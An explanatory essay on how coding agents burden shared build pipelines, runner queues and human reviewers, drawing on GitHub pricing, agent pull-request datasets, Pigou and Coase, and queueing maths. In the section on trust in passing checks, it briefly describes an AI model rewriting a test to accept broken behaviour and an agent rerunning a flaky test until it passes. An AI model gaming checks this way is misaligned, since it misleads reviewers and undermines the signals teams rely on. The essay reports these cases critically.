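# Costs that coding agents impose on shared build systems and teammates

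## How developers and coding agents share a repository and its build system

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a collection of files with a full history of who changed what and when. Most teams use a program called Git, which lets each developer work on a private copy and send changes back to a shared copy, usually hosted on a service such as GitHub. Because many people change the same code at once, most teams also use continuous integration (CI), in which machines automatically build and test the software when someone submits a change.

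Since late 2024, many of those changes have come from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step human direction. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets it to work, gives it access to the same repository, test machines and reviewers that everyone else on the project relies on. How much a change uses these shared resources depends on steps that most software users never see, and even a very small change can illustrate them.

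### One bug fix, from edit to merge

Suppose a developer finds that her team's calendar program shows the wrong date for events on 29 February, and that she can fix it by changing one line. She follows the routine that GitHub recommends and first creates a branch, where she can work without changing the main version of the code. She edits the file, runs the tests on her laptop and makes a commit, which is a recorded change with a short message. GitHub advises developers to put one isolated, complete change in each commit so that the team can later undo it without undoing anything else. So far all the work has run on her laptop, nobody is waiting for her, and the only expense has been her time.

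When a developer pushes, she copies new commits from her laptop to the shared repository, where colleagues can see them. Pushing often starts the tests too. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) describes CI as running its checks every time a developer pushes a change. The developer then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal that others can test, review and merge, and GitHub may automatically ask particular colleagues to review it. If she only wants early comments, she can mark the PR as a draft.

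A pipeline run is one execution of the CI checks, and a runner is the machine that carries it out. On GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, a run can split into as many as 256 jobs, for instance to run the same tests on several operating systems. GitHub limits how many jobs an account can run at once on standard hosted runners: 20 on the Free plan, 60 on Team and 500 on Enterprise. Outside the Enterprise plan, only five of those can be macOS jobs. A developer waits for her own jobs to finish, and if they took the last free slots, a colleague who pushed a minute later waits for them too.

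GitHub charges runner minutes to the owner of the repository, not to the person who started the run, and anyone with write access can start one. A two-core Linux machine costs $0.006 a minute and a Mac $0.062, so a ten-minute run costs six cents on Linux and 62 cents on a Mac. Private repositories get a monthly allowance before charges begin, from 2,000 minutes on the free plan to 50,000 on Enterprise Cloud. Time spent on failed runs also counts as usage. In GitHub's example, a ten-minute workflow fails after five minutes, someone fixes the problem and runs it again, and the owner has used 15 minutes.

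GitHub makes two large exemptions: public repositories pay nothing for standard runners, and teams pay it nothing to run jobs on their own machines ("self-hosted" runners), though they have to buy and maintain those machines. GitHub (2025) said that the prices of its hosted runners had largely subsidised the service that coordinates self-hosted ones, and announced a charge of $0.002 a minute for that service from March 2026. It postponed the charge after customers complained, but went ahead with a cut of up to 39% in the price of hosted runners. GitHub therefore covers most of the machine cost for open-source projects, but volunteers still have to wait for jobs to finish.

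A colleague then reviews the change, which takes attention but hardly any computing. If the reviewer wants something different, the developer commits and pushes again, and the checks can run again on the new version. She could also replace the old commits with a force push, but that causes other problems. Once the reviewer approves, the developer merges the PR into the main branch.

Some teams on busy projects add one more stage, a merge queue, which tests approved changes together, in order, before they reach the main branch. They do this because two changes can each pass their tests and still break the program in combination. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes how this works. Suppose the date fix is second in the queue, behind a colleague's PR. GitHub creates and tests two temporary branches, one with the main code and the colleague's change, and another that also includes the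 date fix. If both pass, both changes merge. If the colleague's change fails, GitHub removes it, rebuilds the second branch without it and waits for new test results, so the date fix needs another run even though it didn't cause the failure. Moving a PR to the top of the queue is worse, because it forces a rebuild of every PR already in progress.

### The same fix in an agent's hands

The operator now gives the calendar bug to a coding agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides Claude Code's work into overlapping phases of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent searches the files for the date function, edits a line, runs the tests and reads the output. If a test fails, it uses the error message to make another edit and repeats the process. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that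 it needs more context from the user.

A developer can go around this loop ten times on a laptop without affecting the rest of the team. Claude Code can also run on cloud machines that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* explains that a session there persists after the user closes the browser. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary working environment that runs on GitHub Actions, so GitHub's agent uses shared Actions minutes while it reads, edits and tests, before it has proposed any changes. A session can last at most 59 minutes, which costs about 35 cents at the two-core Linux rate, a small charge that a developer working on a laptop doesn't incur.

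The totals grow because it is easy to run many copies of an agent. A person tends to fix one bug at a time, while an operator can assign twenty to agents in a morning. Copilot works on one branch per session and opens exactly one PR for each task, so twenty tasks can mean twenty branches and twenty PRs, each with its own checks. Operators can also have Copilot start automatically, either on a schedule or whenever someone files an issue (a bug report or request). *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of such arrangements, covers 9,265 CI workflows that call on coding agents. In repositories like these, the pipeline starts an agent whose push can then trigger the pipeline again.

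In an experiment described in GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice*, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests for a project over 45 days, in small daily PRs, and raised the share of code under test from about 5% to nearly all of it. GitHub puts the price at around $80 of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for model use. The tests may well have been a bargain, but the $80 excludes the runner minutes for all those PRs and the time developers spent reviewing them. Any of the new tests that joined the regular checks will also take up runner time whenever a colleague pushes.

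### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on whether agents behave differently from people in these respects uses a single dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 agent PRs from 116,211 GitHub repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. Most studies use a filtered subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (public bookmarks by GitHub users), which also includes commits, comments and reviews. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) presented an earlier release with 456,535 PRs and a popularity threshold of 500 stars, which is why some papers give smaller totals under the same name.

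Five agents wrote the PRs in the subset: OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799, GitHub Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that an agent's work is identified in the dataset by its bot account, by labels that the agent's platform adds, or by traces in the commit records. The count would miss an agent's work that had none of these signs because the user submitted the code under a personal name.

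A few projects heavily influence any average over these PRs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew 19,403 candidate PRs from the subset and found that one repository, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of them and that the two largest repositories together supplied 57.5%. Those two repositories must therefore account for about a third of the whole subset.

The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The subset's agent PRs run from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), and the agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so failure rates from AIDev describe earlier agents. The data also cover only public projects, where standard runner minutes are free, so AIDev is a poor guide to how agents behave, or how operators restrain them, inside a company that pays for runner time every month.

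### Where an agent's habits can differ from a person's

A person commonly works until the fix seems right and then pushes once, or a few times. Petri's *GitHub Launches New Copilot AI Agent That Could Replace Your Late-Night Debugging* quotes GitHub's description of its Copilot agent at launch, which said the agent "regularly pushes its changes to a draft pull request as git commits". This helps a supervisor follow the work, but if the repository tests every push, it also tests half-finished work. GitHub now lets users iterate with Copilot on a branch before any pull request exists, which avoids the checks that start only with a pull request.

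The evidence so far doesn't establish that agents push far more than people do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code PRs from early 2025 with 567 human PRs by the same developers in the same repositories. Project maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted agent PRs and 58.5% of the accepted human PRs without revision. Among the PRs that needed revision, the number of extra commits did not differ significantly between the two groups. Commits are only a rough measure of pushes, however, because one push can carry one commit or a dozen. An agent that works in a developer's terminal while the developer reads along is also a different case from one that runs unattended in the cloud.

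The second difference is what happens after a check fails, and failures were not rare. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,837 completed runs that agents in the AIDev subset triggered. About 7% of Copilot's runs failed, 23% of Devin's and 28% of Cursor's. The paper gives no human baseline, and it has too few runs from Codex (180) and Claude (37) to rank them, even though Codex wrote most of the PRs in the subset.

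When a check fails, a developer will often reproduce the failure on her laptop and push again only when the fix works there, or she may leave it until morning. An agent can respond immediately at any hour. Anthropic's *Web quickstart* describes an "Auto-fix" feature through which Claude responds to failed checks and review comments. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* explains that the desktop version watches a PR in the background and attempts repairs while the user does something else. If the agent tests each repair in its own environment first, the team gets a working PR sooner, with perhaps one more run of the shared pipeline. If the agent uses the shared pipeline to test its repairs, each attempt requires a commit, a push and a run.

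*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports on agents that wrote a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. When CI failed on a PR, an automatic workflow passed the error output to a repair agent, which verified its correction and pushed a new commit. CI then checked the branch again. A separate automatic reviewer could also send work back for repair. The reviewer and the repair agent could have triggered each other indefinitely, so the project's designers added a marker to repair commits and set the review workflow to skip any commit that had it. They also had the system look up the latest checks and skip a redundant run when a newer build had already passed. In one case, two repair commits followed a review, and a third pass found nothing left to fix and stopped.

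Developers also tend to know more than agents about what their teammates are doing. The developer with the calendar bug has probably heard that a colleague is rewriting the date code this week, or noticed a branch with a telling name. An agent starts with its task and whatever it can look up. By default, Copilot can read issues and past PRs in the repository where it is working, but it can't look up a plan that nobody has written down. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) lists duplicate PRs among the reasons that agent PRs go unmerged, and argues that agents need to get better at finding existing or ongoing work before they open new PRs.

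Agent PRs usually overlap in time. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of the agent PRs in the AIDev subset were open at the same time as another agent PR in the same repository. A handful of very large projects inflate that figure, and only 40.2% of repositories had any such overlap. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both PRs came from the same brand of agent. Some of those pairs will be from one operator running many copies, and others from two developers using the same agent, neither aware of the other's task.

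## What counts as a cost imposed on others

When two developers' agents edit the same file at once, at least one developer will probably lose time, though neither chose to impose that loss. Economists call such a loss an external cost. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou described a basic case in which one person does paid work for another and incidentally harms other people, who can't enforce compensation. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), economists don't all define the term the same way, but they generally mean an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices don't reflect.

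A coding agent's action in a shared repository has an external cost if it leaves someone other than the operator worse off than they would have been without it, and that person neither agreed to the loss nor receives anything for it. The agent doesn't count as a separate party because it has no budget or working time to lose. The comparison with what would have happened otherwise matters because an agent can use a machine that is expensive to own for an hour without leaving anyone worse off.

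Pigou argued that people who look only at their own gains and losses will do too much of some things and too little of others. Suppose an action is worth *b* to the operator, costs her *c* and costs everyone else *e*. She will take it whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but the group gains only if *b* is greater than *c* + *e*. For example, an agent might push an untested edit to save its operator a minute, which is worth a dollar to her. The push starts a ten-minute run on a Mac, which costs the repository's owner 62 cents, and a colleague whose time is also worth a dollar a minute waits ten minutes behind it. The operator gains a dollar's worth of time, at a cost to everyone else of $10.62.

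Whether a cost is external depends on who counts as the operator. If both developers work for the same company, the company pays for the runner and both salaries, so none of the cost is external to it. The economist Ronald Coase observed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a firm can replace bargains between the people involved with an administrative decision. A manager could in principle weigh the dollar against the $10.62, but in practice may never see the second number. In *The Coding Agent CI Bill That Doubled Without a Postmortem*, Pan describes a company whose CI bill rose 130% in six weeks before its finance department noticed. The agents had saved money in the labour budget but increased spending from the infrastructure budget, which belonged to a different team. Pan doesn't name the company, so the story only illustrates how this can happen. It is still a good reason to count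 only the person or team that set the agent to work as the operator, even within a single firm.

### Five kinds of external cost

Money is the easiest of these costs to see and to undo. playpark's *GitHub Actionsの無料枠が月の途中で尽きる* (2026), a blog post by a small Japanese software company, describes an organisation on GitHub's Free plan that had used 1,893 of its 2,000 monthly minutes by 13 October, leaving 107 for the remaining 18 days. One repository had used more than 70% of the allowance, leaving less for the others. Part of the problem was that GitHub rounds every job up to a whole minute. A short job that checked which packages had changed ran 164 times and used 179 minutes of the allowance for 36 minutes of work. playpark doesn't blame agents for this, but an agent that makes many small pushes would run into the same rounding. The shortage lasts until the allowance resets at the start of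 the next billing cycle, unless the owner pays for more minutes, and the operator can reimburse the owner for those.

Delay is harder to make up for. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines common-pool resources, from which it is hard to exclude anyone and where one person's use leaves less for others. Its examples include fishing grounds, bridges and mainframe computers, whose users share processing units. Overfishing can destroy a fishery's ability to produce more fish, whereas a bridge near its limit mostly just becomes congested. A pool of runners is like the bridge, because the delay ends when the queue clears. An operator can shorten the delay by cancelling runs that nobody needs any more, but that doesn't give a colleague back the half hour she has already waited.

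Damage to shared records persists after the action that caused it. If an agent's force push removes a colleague's commits from a branch, they stay missing until someone notices and restores them, which requires a copy of the commits and permission to push. Abandoned branches and PRs also remain until someone with the right access deletes or closes them. Pigou discussed a similar problem with tenant farmers, who near the end of a lease often took so much out of the land that its yield fell for years afterwards. An operator who sends an agent into a project for one task and never comes back has similarly little reason to leave things in order.

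An agent can also use up its teammates' attention. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, treat reviewers' time and expertise as a commons that contributors can exhaust, and cite a team with six reviewers that received 30 PRs a day. In a survey of 239 people with code review experience, 77.8% said the number of PRs needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). These are self-reports, and some of the increase could have other causes. One respondent complained of changes that save the author ten minutes but take an hour to review. The demand on a reviewer ends when she finishes or closes the PR, but she can't recover the time she spent, even if later PRs are better.

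The slowest cost to recover from is a loss of trust in signals such as the green check GitHub displays when a change passes its tests. The check is useful because it lets a reviewer skip some work. Baltes and colleagues give the example of an AI model that rewrites a test to accept broken behaviour. An agent can do similar damage by rerunning a flaky test, one that can pass or fail on the same code, until it passes. In both cases the change gets a green check, and reviewers learn to trust later checks less.

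Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they were to accept changes without further explanation, assuming that CI had passed. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI-written one. They treat that gap as an upper bound on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Even a much smaller gap would mean that careful contributors have to explain more because of what careless ones did. Contributors can rebuild reviewers' trust over many sound changes, if reviewers are still willing to look at them, but an operator can't restore it with a command or with money.

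### Token bills, bugs and break-ins

An agent's token bill is usually a private cost, because the operator pays it and can decide whether the result was worth the money. Token spending is an external cost only when someone else has to pay for it, as when one developer's agent creates a merge conflict and a colleague pays $4 in tokens for another agent to resolve it. Xu and colleagues list token spending, wasted CI time and tired maintainers as likely costs of conflicting agent PRs, but they didn't measure any of the three.

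Defects are separate from an agent's footprint because they are in the product, while the footprint comes from how the agent worked. An agent can use forty pipeline runs to deliver a flawless one-line fix, or introduce a serious bug in a single push that puts almost no burden on the team until the bug appears. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agent PRs in popular repositories needed no more follow-up work per line than human PRs in the 90 days after merging. This is reassuring about code quality, but it doesn't show how many runs or reviews the changes took before merging.

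Technical debt, the burden that a change made for an immediate need can place on later work, is a borderline case. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates two sources of it, poor code and test failures that carry forward into later tasks. A failing test left on the main branch is closer to an external cost than poor code that a reviewer had the chance to reject, because every teammate who starts from that branch gets a test failure they didn't cause.

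The costs here arise from actions within the agent's permissions. They differ from security breaches, which involve access that someone had no right to use and which teams already have rules and people to handle. An agent with write access may push forty times in an afternoon without breaking a rule, so a security review is unlikely to catch it.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent runs the full pipeline at three in the morning, when the machines are idle. If the team owns the machines, the run delays nobody and uses only a little electricity, so the external cost is close to zero and the agent has no reason to hold back. If the team rents runners from GitHub, the owner pays the same rate per minute as during the day. The agent would also need to check that the machines are idle, because teammates in Tokyo may be using them when it is three in the morning in London.

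A team's rules may require a rerun, for example after every change to a PR. The rerun uses machine time and may keep a colleague waiting, but the team chose the rule and presumably thinks the delay is worth it. But the team didn't choose how often the agent would trigger the rule. If the agent pushes ten half-finished versions when one push would have been enough, the rule required all ten runs, but nine of them happened because of how the agent worked.

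Free runners for public projects are harder to classify. GitHub (2025) put their use that year at 11.5 billion minutes, worth about $184 million. GitHub offers them voluntarily and presumably benefits from having the projects on its platform, so the money is mostly not an external cost under the definition, although its paying customers may be covering part of it. GitHub also owns the pool of runners and limits its use. It caps simultaneous jobs and terminates runs beyond 500 queued in ten seconds for a single repository. The pool is therefore not "open access", a term *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses for a resource that nobody owns or regulates, where total use can exceed what the resource can sustain.

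These limits change who bears the cost. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) classifies goods by how much one person's use subtracts from another's and how hard it is to keep people out. GitHub can easily keep people out, but a volunteer project can't so easily keep its own contributors from using its limited job slots. An agent that fills those slots delays the project's work, even though no one gets a bill.

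The last case is a repository with one developer, who owns it, runs the agent and pays for everything. Wasteful runs there impose no cost on anyone else unless the repository shares a monthly allowance with others, as in playpark's example. The agent can also impose costs if other people have copied the code and rely on its history, because a force push can then disrupt their work.

### Should an agent count these costs?

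An agent could pursue its task and leave these costs for others to manage. The argument that it should take them into account runs as follows:

1. The action uses something that other people on the project need.
2. Those people did not choose the action, and nobody compensates them for it.
3. The agent can foresee the effect.
4. A cheaper action would do the task as well.
5. So the agent should take the cheaper action, or ask if it can't tell whether that action would do.

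The conclusion also depends on a moral assumption, that it is wrong to make other people worse off for no gain. Few people would dispute this, and it requires very little of the operator, who gets the same result either way. The argument doesn't resolve cases where the action that burdens others less is also slower or less reliable. Those cases require weighing delay to one person against risk to another, which depends on decision rules outside this argument.

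When the runners are busy, each job that one person runs makes someone else wait. A manager might reply that the company bought the runners for developers to use and that leaving them idle wastes money, but that only justifies using machines that would otherwise be idle, as in the night-time case. Whether a job delays others therefore depends on how busy the machines are, which an agent can sometimes look up and otherwise has to guess.

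The guess is riskier for an agent than for a person, because many copies of the same model may make the same guess at once. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Baltes and colleagues report a similar problem in software, where people running the same AI tools reported the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

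In the road experiment, the agents experienced much of the delay themselves. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because the people took the emptier road. People on a team with one queue for its runners have no such alternative. An agent's assumption that "the machines are probably free" therefore works more like a policy than a single decision, and the agent should consider what happens if every copy acts on it.

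A team's decision to adopt an agent can count as consent to some of the burdens the agent creates. Coase quotes an English judgment of 1879, which held that what would be a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a wealthy part of London, would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey, which was full of tanneries. Similarly, a team that sets up a repository for agents to experiment in can't reasonably complain about the disruption those experiments cause there. But consent to ordinary pushes and reviews doesn't extend to a rewritten history, and the people who consented may not be the people affected. Baltes and colleagues describe executives who require developers to use AI tools, which increases the number of PRs without adding reviewers. In an open-source project, an outsider can send an agent's work to maintainers who never adopted an agent. Employers pay reviewers for their hours, but according to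 Baltes and colleagues, companies that reward people for the number of PRs they submit credit the contributors and not the reviewers.

Many economists would object to the claim that an agent can foresee the effects. An agent doesn't know which colleague has a deadline, but it could learn from a price that the machines are scarce without knowing why. On this view, operators should pay for what they use, platforms should set limits, and agents should get on with their tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a stronger form of the objection. If several agents draw on a daily pool of credits for a paid service, none has a reason to save any, because the others can take whatever it leaves. The paper concludes that shared rules have to enforce restraint.

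Prices and limits would address much of this problem, but at present they cover mainly machine time. Nobody charges an operator for a reviewer's time or for the loss of trust in passing checks. Coase explained that such markets are often missing because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, record the terms and enforce them, which can cost more than the harm itself. Later economists turned his examples of costless bargaining into a theorem, but *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) points out that Coase meant them as little more than a convenient fiction. Agents on the same team also differ from rivals competing for credits, because when one agent skips a run, a colleague may be able to finish work earlier. An agent only needs to know that a push starts the full pipeline, which it can usually learn from the repository's configuration files. It doesn't need to foresee the exact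 cost.

The objection to the idea of a cheaper action is the hardest to answer, because slower agents also impose costs on the team. Coase argued that such harm runs in both directions. In his example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. An agent that waits an hour to save a colleague five minutes has made matters worse. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI should replace human reviewers, says that developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and counts the resulting delay as a separate cost. An agent that asked permission before every push would add to that load, using developers' attention to save machine time.

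This objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it. "Cheaper" has to mean cheaper for everyone together, including the operator's delay and the time someone spends answering a question. In Coase's farming example, a third steer in a neighbour's herd destroys another $3 of crops, so the herd should grow only if that steer is worth more than its other costs plus the $3. With four steers, the total damage reaches $10, and a $9 fence becomes worth building. Similarly, an agent's third pipeline run may be worth the wait it causes when the tenth isn't, and a team may do well to buy separate runners for its agents once the delays cost more than the machines.

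### Who is responsible

Suppose an agent pushes thirty times in an afternoon, each push starts a full pipeline, and a colleague misses a release because her run is stuck in the queue. The agent can't compensate her, and punishing it would mean nothing. But only the agent was in a position to consider each push before it happened, and it could have tested in its own environment and pushed once. The agent therefore has a duty to choose well among its available actions and to report honestly the resources it used. This duty doesn't relieve any person of liability.

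The operator has to answer for the result because they gave the agent its task and permissions and get the benefit. Some reviewers already expect this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known human would maintain AI-written code before they would review it. Baltes and colleagues quote a norm that some developers follow, "It's not AI's code, it's my code". It seems fair to apply this norm to the thirty runs as well. An operator may also choose to start twenty agents at once, which none of the agents can detect from its own task.

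The company that builds an agent sets its default behavior. If the default is to push after every edit, the agent will do so in thousands of repositories. *Not All Agents Are Equal* compared five agents with the same human baseline on how often teams later undid, or reverted, merged changes. The odds of a revert were half the human level for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. People may give different agents different tasks, and reverts measure quality more than the load on shared systems and teammates, but a gap that wide suggests that operators can't correct for everything the company decides.

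The platform has information about the whole queue, which no single agent or operator has, and it can refuse a run before it starts. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes a GitHub service that runs coding agents inside Actions with read-only access by default, runs steps that make changes in separate jobs with their own permissions, and has budget controls. These protections don't cover workflows in which someone has given the agent direct write permission or added custom jobs, so a team that sets up such a workflow is responsible for the safeguards that GitHub's defaults would have provided.

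## Pipeline runs and the queue for shared machines

A developer who pushes a one-line fix can start dozens of jobs on shared machines. Most of these jobs repeat preparation that another job did a few minutes earlier, so ten small pushes can use almost ten times as much machine time as one push containing all the same changes.

### What one push sets off

A team can attach several workflows to the same push, such as one for tests and one for security scans, and each workflow can split into many jobs. In the AIDev subset, Shah and colleagues matched 88,576 commits to 208,843 workflow runs, or about 2.4 runs per commit and 6.2 per PR. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) collected 99,976 runs for 8,031 agent PRs that changed YAML files, the format teams use for CI settings, or about 12 runs per PR. The runs-per-PR figures don't measure how often agents pushed, because two pushes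 that each start three workflows produce the same count as six pushes that each start one.

A job usually begins on a clean machine, so it must fetch the repository, install the program's libraries and perhaps build a test database before it can run any tests. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes this process for Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans that AI agents wrote almost entirely. Every PR started a run that built the server and then ran browser tests in eight parallel groups, called shards. Each shard created its own database and applied more than 900 past database changes in sequence. A full run took about 13 minutes, but the average run used 70 minutes of machine time across all its jobs.

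Splitting tests into shards gives developers results sooner but requires more preparation. If each shard needs *u* minutes to prepare and the tests take *T* minutes in total, then *k* shards finish in *u* + *T*/*k* minutes and use *ku* + *T* minutes of machine time. With four minutes of preparation and 40 minutes of tests, going from six shards to eight shortens the wait from 10.7 minutes to nine and raises machine time from 64 minutes to 72. Zabriskie also went from six shards to eight, because one shard had become too slow. That is sensible for a project with a few pushes a day, but every push repeats the extra preparation.

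Teams can avoid repeating some of the preparation by storing files that jobs often need in a cache, but each job then has to download the cached files. In *CI is changing*, a post for the CI vendor Depot, Galbraith (2026) describes how the software company Linear changed its pipeline. Linear preinstalled common libraries on its CI machines so that jobs didn't have to download them, and it removed some caches because they were slowing jobs down. With these and about ten other changes, Linear cut the wait for a PR to about five minutes while running four times as many tests.

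Fetching the code also puts a load on the server that stores it. Thompson and Esponda describe this problem at Datadog, a monitoring software company, in *20× the CI traffic without getting slower*. For each fetch, the server has to work out what the job lacks and compress it into a package, which can take several seconds of processor time for one of Datadog's large repositories. After a push to a busy branch, many jobs make the same request at once. Datadog now stores finished packages for reuse, and these serve about half of the requests that would otherwise need a new one.

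Thompson and Esponda say that growing use of coding agents increased Datadog's Git traffic roughly tenfold. Some of the requests came from agents and other internal tools that copied whole repositories to look up a single file or see which files had changed, not to run tests. Even a shallow copy of a large repository, which leaves out most of the history, takes about 75 seconds and keeps a processor core busy for most of that time. Datadog added a service that does these lookups directly in less than a tenth of a second.

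GitHub has the same problem on a larger scale. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that a push there can lead to thousands of reads as CI jobs copy the repository and security scanners examine it. GitHub had 473 billion Git events in August 2026 and has about 3.35 billion pushes a month, an average of only about 140 events per push, presumably because most projects have few automatic checks. An agent's push to a large company's main repository can therefore create far more work than the same push to a quiet hobby project.

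### How much one job delays the others

Engineers can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how long a job waits for a busy runner and how much it delays the jobs behind it.

Suppose a team has one runner that takes jobs in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random, λ of them per minute on average, and take *S* minutes on average. Their lengths vary in such a way that a job already in progress still has *S* minutes to go on average (an exponential distribution). The runner is busy for a share *r* = λ*S* of the time, which is its utilisation. The average wait *W* then follows in three steps:

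1. A new job finds *N* jobs ahead of it on average, counting the one in progress, and each needs another *S* minutes. So *W* = *NS*.
2. Each job spends *W* + *S* minutes waiting and running, so the average number of jobs present is *N* = λ(*W* + *S*). This is Little's law, which holds for queues in general.
3. Combining the two gives *W* = λ*S*(*W* + *S*) = *r*(*W* + *S*), and therefore *W* = *rS*/(1 − *r*).

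If the team adds jobs at a small extra rate of *d* per minute, utilisation rises by *Sd* and each job's wait grows by *S*²*d*/(1 − *r*)². The λ jobs that arrive each minute therefore wait an extra λ*S*²*d*/(1 − *r*)² minutes in total. Dividing by *d* gives the delay that each extra job causes other people, *rS*/(1 − *r*)².

With ten-minute jobs and a runner that is busy 80% of the time, a job waits 40 minutes on average and delays other jobs by a total of 200 minutes. At 50%, it waits 10 minutes and delays others by 20. A ten-minute job can cause 200 minutes of delay because it holds up every job that arrives before the runner is next idle, which can take a long time when the runner is busy. The delay to others is always 1/(1 − *r*) times the job's own wait, where *r* is the fraction of time the runner is busy. An operator who notices only how long her own agent waits therefore sees a sixth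 of the total delay at 80%, and a smaller share when the runner is busier.

Most teams have more than one runner. When several runners share a queue, a job waits only if all of them are busy. Under the same assumptions, delays are much shorter than with one runner at the same utilisation. The table shows the average delays in minutes for ten-minute jobs.

| Utilisation | One runner: own wait | One runner: delay to others | Ten runners: own wait | Ten runners: delay to others |
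|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 200 | 2 | 17 |
| 95% | 190 | 3,800 | 17 | 377 |

With ten runners at 50% utilization, an extra run by an agent delays its teammates by only half a minute in total, but at 95% it delays them by more than six hours. The agent's operator might not notice, because her own job waits only 17 minutes.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If every job took exactly ten minutes, both one-runner figures would halve. Waits can also be longer than the table shows, because agents' jobs often arrive together. If twenty agents each start a ten-minute job at the same time on a single idle runner, a colleague who pushes a moment later waits 200 minutes, even if the runner is then idle for the rest of the day. Splitting runs into shards has a similar effect. Three runs with eight shards each need 24 job slots, and an account on GitHub's Free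 plan has 20.

Developers can work on something else while their jobs are in the queue, so the waiting time is not always lost. They may find it hard to pick up the first task again later, though. A company can also rent more runners, which shortens the queue but raises its bill.

### How fast the load is growing

Smith reports that GitHub counted 3.26 billion Actions runs in September 2026, more than 1,200 every second and four times as many as a year earlier. It also counted 7.38 billion commits that month, more than five times the total for September 2025. In a statement of 3 April that year, quoted by the Hacker News user eddyg, GitHub's chief operating officer said that the machine time used by Actions had grown from 500 million minutes a week in 2023 to 1 billion in 2025, and had reached 2.1 billion so far that week. Supplying 2.1 billion minutes in a week would take about 208,000 machines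 running day and night. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, GitHub needed 4 million extra processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage to handle the growth.

Coding agents account for a large part of this activity, though GitHub's figures don't show exactly how much. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) summarises GitHub's annual Octoverse report, in which the share of PRs that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. GitHub counted 110 million such PRs in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that other PRs also increased, from around 90 million to as many as 165 million, either because people were submitting more of their own work or because GitHub couldn't recognise some of the agents' work.

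Companies that rely heavily on agents have seen even faster growth. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports a 25-fold increase in the company's CI jobs over six months. Anthropic already had a system that selected which tests to run for each change, but had to patch it three times before finding a lasting solution. Galbraith explains that the system couldn't keep up with the number of jobs, so Anthropic often reran tests it could have skipped. Some of the 25-fold growth may therefore have come from these reruns.

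Over roughly the same period, the number of code changes merged at Anthropic also rose, from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Anthropic (2026). The second number looks like a peak rather than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. The increase would then be about sevenfold by early September and twelvefold on the busiest day.

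Willison also quotes Anthropic's figure of about 25 million code checkouts a day for CI, where each checkout gives one job a copy of the files. Anthropic merges between 17,000 and 30,000 changes a day, so it makes roughly 800 to 1,500 checkouts per merged change, including those for repeated attempts and for changes it never merged. A compressed copy of its main repository is more than 25 gigabytes, so if every job downloaded the whole thing, the traffic would exceed 600 petabytes a day. Anthropic replaced Git with its own system partly to avoid this. Few other teams have repositories this large or use agents this much, so Anthropic's experience is better evidence of how far the load can grow than of what a typical team should expect.

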